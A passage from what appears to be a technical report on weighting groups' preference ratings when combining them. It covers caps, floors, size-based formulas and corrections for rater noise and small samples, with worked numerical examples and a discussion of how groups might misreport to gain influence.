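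This largely solves the problem of estimation error when there are outcomes to learn from. For preferences, there is no past accuracy to use in the second step. A developer could switch between equal and learned weights on some other basis. APPA, for example, returns to a plain average when the groups' scores are nearly alike. But a sudden switch gives people near the threshold a strong reason to misreport. If three groups' average scores were 0.84, 0.75 and 0.66, APPA's rule would weight them equally. The last group could trigger the learned weights by lowering its reported scores by 0.02, which would raise its own weight from 0.33 to about 0.68. A developer can publish such a threshold, but a group that loses influence may find it hard to accept that such a small change mattered so much.

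### Caps and floors

A floor is the lowest weight a group can have, and a cap is the highest. Forecasters often use a floor of zero. Wang and colleagues describe tests in which regression with no negative weights was at least as accurate as a plain average and better than other kinds of regression. But Diebold and Shin point out that requiring weights to be non-negative and add up to 1 makes some of them exactly zero. A group with zero weight has no say, so the floor needs to be above zero when the weights are for people.

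To apply a floor, the developer raises any weight below it to that level and reduces the others in proportion, repeating this if another weight falls below the floor. With learned weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a floor of 0.15 gives 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15, and policy X still wins. A floor of 0.20 gives 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20, and policy Y wins.

Capping the largest group's weight may not help the smallest group much. If A's weight can't exceed 0.5 and the other groups share the excess in proportion to their own weights, the weights become 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. B gets three quarters of the weight A loses, and X still wins.

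Caps and floors prevent extreme estimation errors but leave smaller ones unchanged. They also limit what people can gain by lying. With a cap of 0.4, group A's understatement would raise its weight from 0.2 to 0.4, a gain of 0.2 instead of the 0.58 it would gain without the cap. But a floor rewards groups for splitting. If group C split in two, a floor of 0.2 would guarantee its members a combined weight of 0.4.

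These limits are easy to publish and explain, but someone has to justify their levels and decide what counts as a group. If C has 10 percent of the population and A has 60 percent, weights of 0.20 and 0.53 give each member of C 2.25 times the influence of each member of A. The two groups may disagree about whether this is necessary protection for C or unequal treatment of A.

### Unequal weights from a published rule

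Developers can set weights with a published formula based on facts about the groups, instead of estimating the weights from ratings. For example, each group's weight can be proportional to its number of members raised to a power a. Groups count equally when a is 0, and people count equally when a is 1. When a is 0.5, weights are proportional to the square root of group size, which favours small groups less than weighting all groups equally.

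For groups with 60, 30 and 10 members, the square-root rule gives weights of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and policy Y wins. Policy X wins when the exponent a is above about 0.61. The developer can get the group sizes from a census but has to choose a on other grounds.

If the membership figures are accurate, these weights have no estimation error, and nobody can change them by altering their ratings. But people can still try to change the facts the formula uses. Under the square-root rule, group A could split into two groups of 30 and raise its combined weight from 0.47 to 0.56, which would make X win. Splitting changes the combined weight unless a is 1. DecompR's fixed weights have a similar weakness, because travellers could get a larger weight by listing mild preferences as strict requirements.

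The developer can publish these weights in advance, as with equal weights, but that adds legitimacy only if the developer chooses the rule before knowing which answer it would favour. Someone who had already seen the scores could pick a value of a that makes X or Y win and then present the rule as neutral.

### Correcting the scores and fixing the weights

A developer can also learn how reliable the ratings are without giving reliable people more say. The developer corrects each group's scores for errors, then combines the groups using fixed weights.

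Suppose 74 percent of group C's recorded choices favour Y. The developer asks some members to make the same comparison twice, with the answers in a different order, and they contradict themselves 18 percent of the time. If slips are random and equally likely in both directions, this means that 10 percent of choices are slips, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. With a slip rate of e, the corrected share is

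(recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.80

The correction doesn't penalise anyone for disagreeing with others, but it makes random sampling error 25 percent larger because it divides by 0.8. People could also exploit it. If C's members deliberately contradicted themselves on 32 percent of the repeated questions without changing their other choices, the estimated slip rate would be 20 percent and the corrected share would rise to 90 percent. Disguising the repeated questions would make this harder. The developer must also judge whether people who change their answers are careless or torn between the options.

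#### When a group has few raters

If only a few members of C rate the policies, their average scores may be far from the group's true scores. A standard remedy is to shrink the scores towards the overall mean:

corrected score = r × observed score + (1 − r) × overall mean

The reliability r increases with the number of raters. Suppose true scores vary between groups and policies with a standard deviation of 0.15, and one rater's score contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.45. The noise then has nine times the variance of the true scores, so r = k/(k + 9) for k raters. In the table's example, C's raters give X an average of 0.1 and Y an average of 0.7, the overall mean is 0.57, and A and B have so many raters that their scores need no correction. Each group has a weight of one third.

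| Raters from C | r | C's score for X | C's score for Y | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores not shrunk | – | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 27 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

With three raters, X wins although C's weight hasn't changed. Shrinking has reduced the gap between C's two scores from 0.60 to 0.15, which is less than A's gap of 0.20. The result is the same as if the developer had kept the scores unchanged and cut C's weight to a quarter of the weight of each other group, giving weights of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11.

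Shrinking gives the best estimate of C's true scores if they come from the same distribution as everyone else's. But it treats unusual scores as probable noise, so it works against a group whose views really are unusual. Suppose C's true gap is 0.6 and the noise is normally distributed. With three raters, the developer would wrongly choose X 14 percent of the time without shrinking and 71 percent with it. If C's members were indifferent, X would be the right choice, and the developer would wrongly choose Y 29 percent of the time without shrinking and less than 2 percent with it.

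More data from C would reduce both kinds of mistake. With 27 raters and a true gap of 0.6, the developer would choose Y more than 99 percent of the time with or without shrinking. If more raters aren't available, the developer must decide which mistake is worse, ideally before seeing which policy benefits. An auditor who checked only the weights would find that C had its full third, so the developer should publish each group's reliability too.
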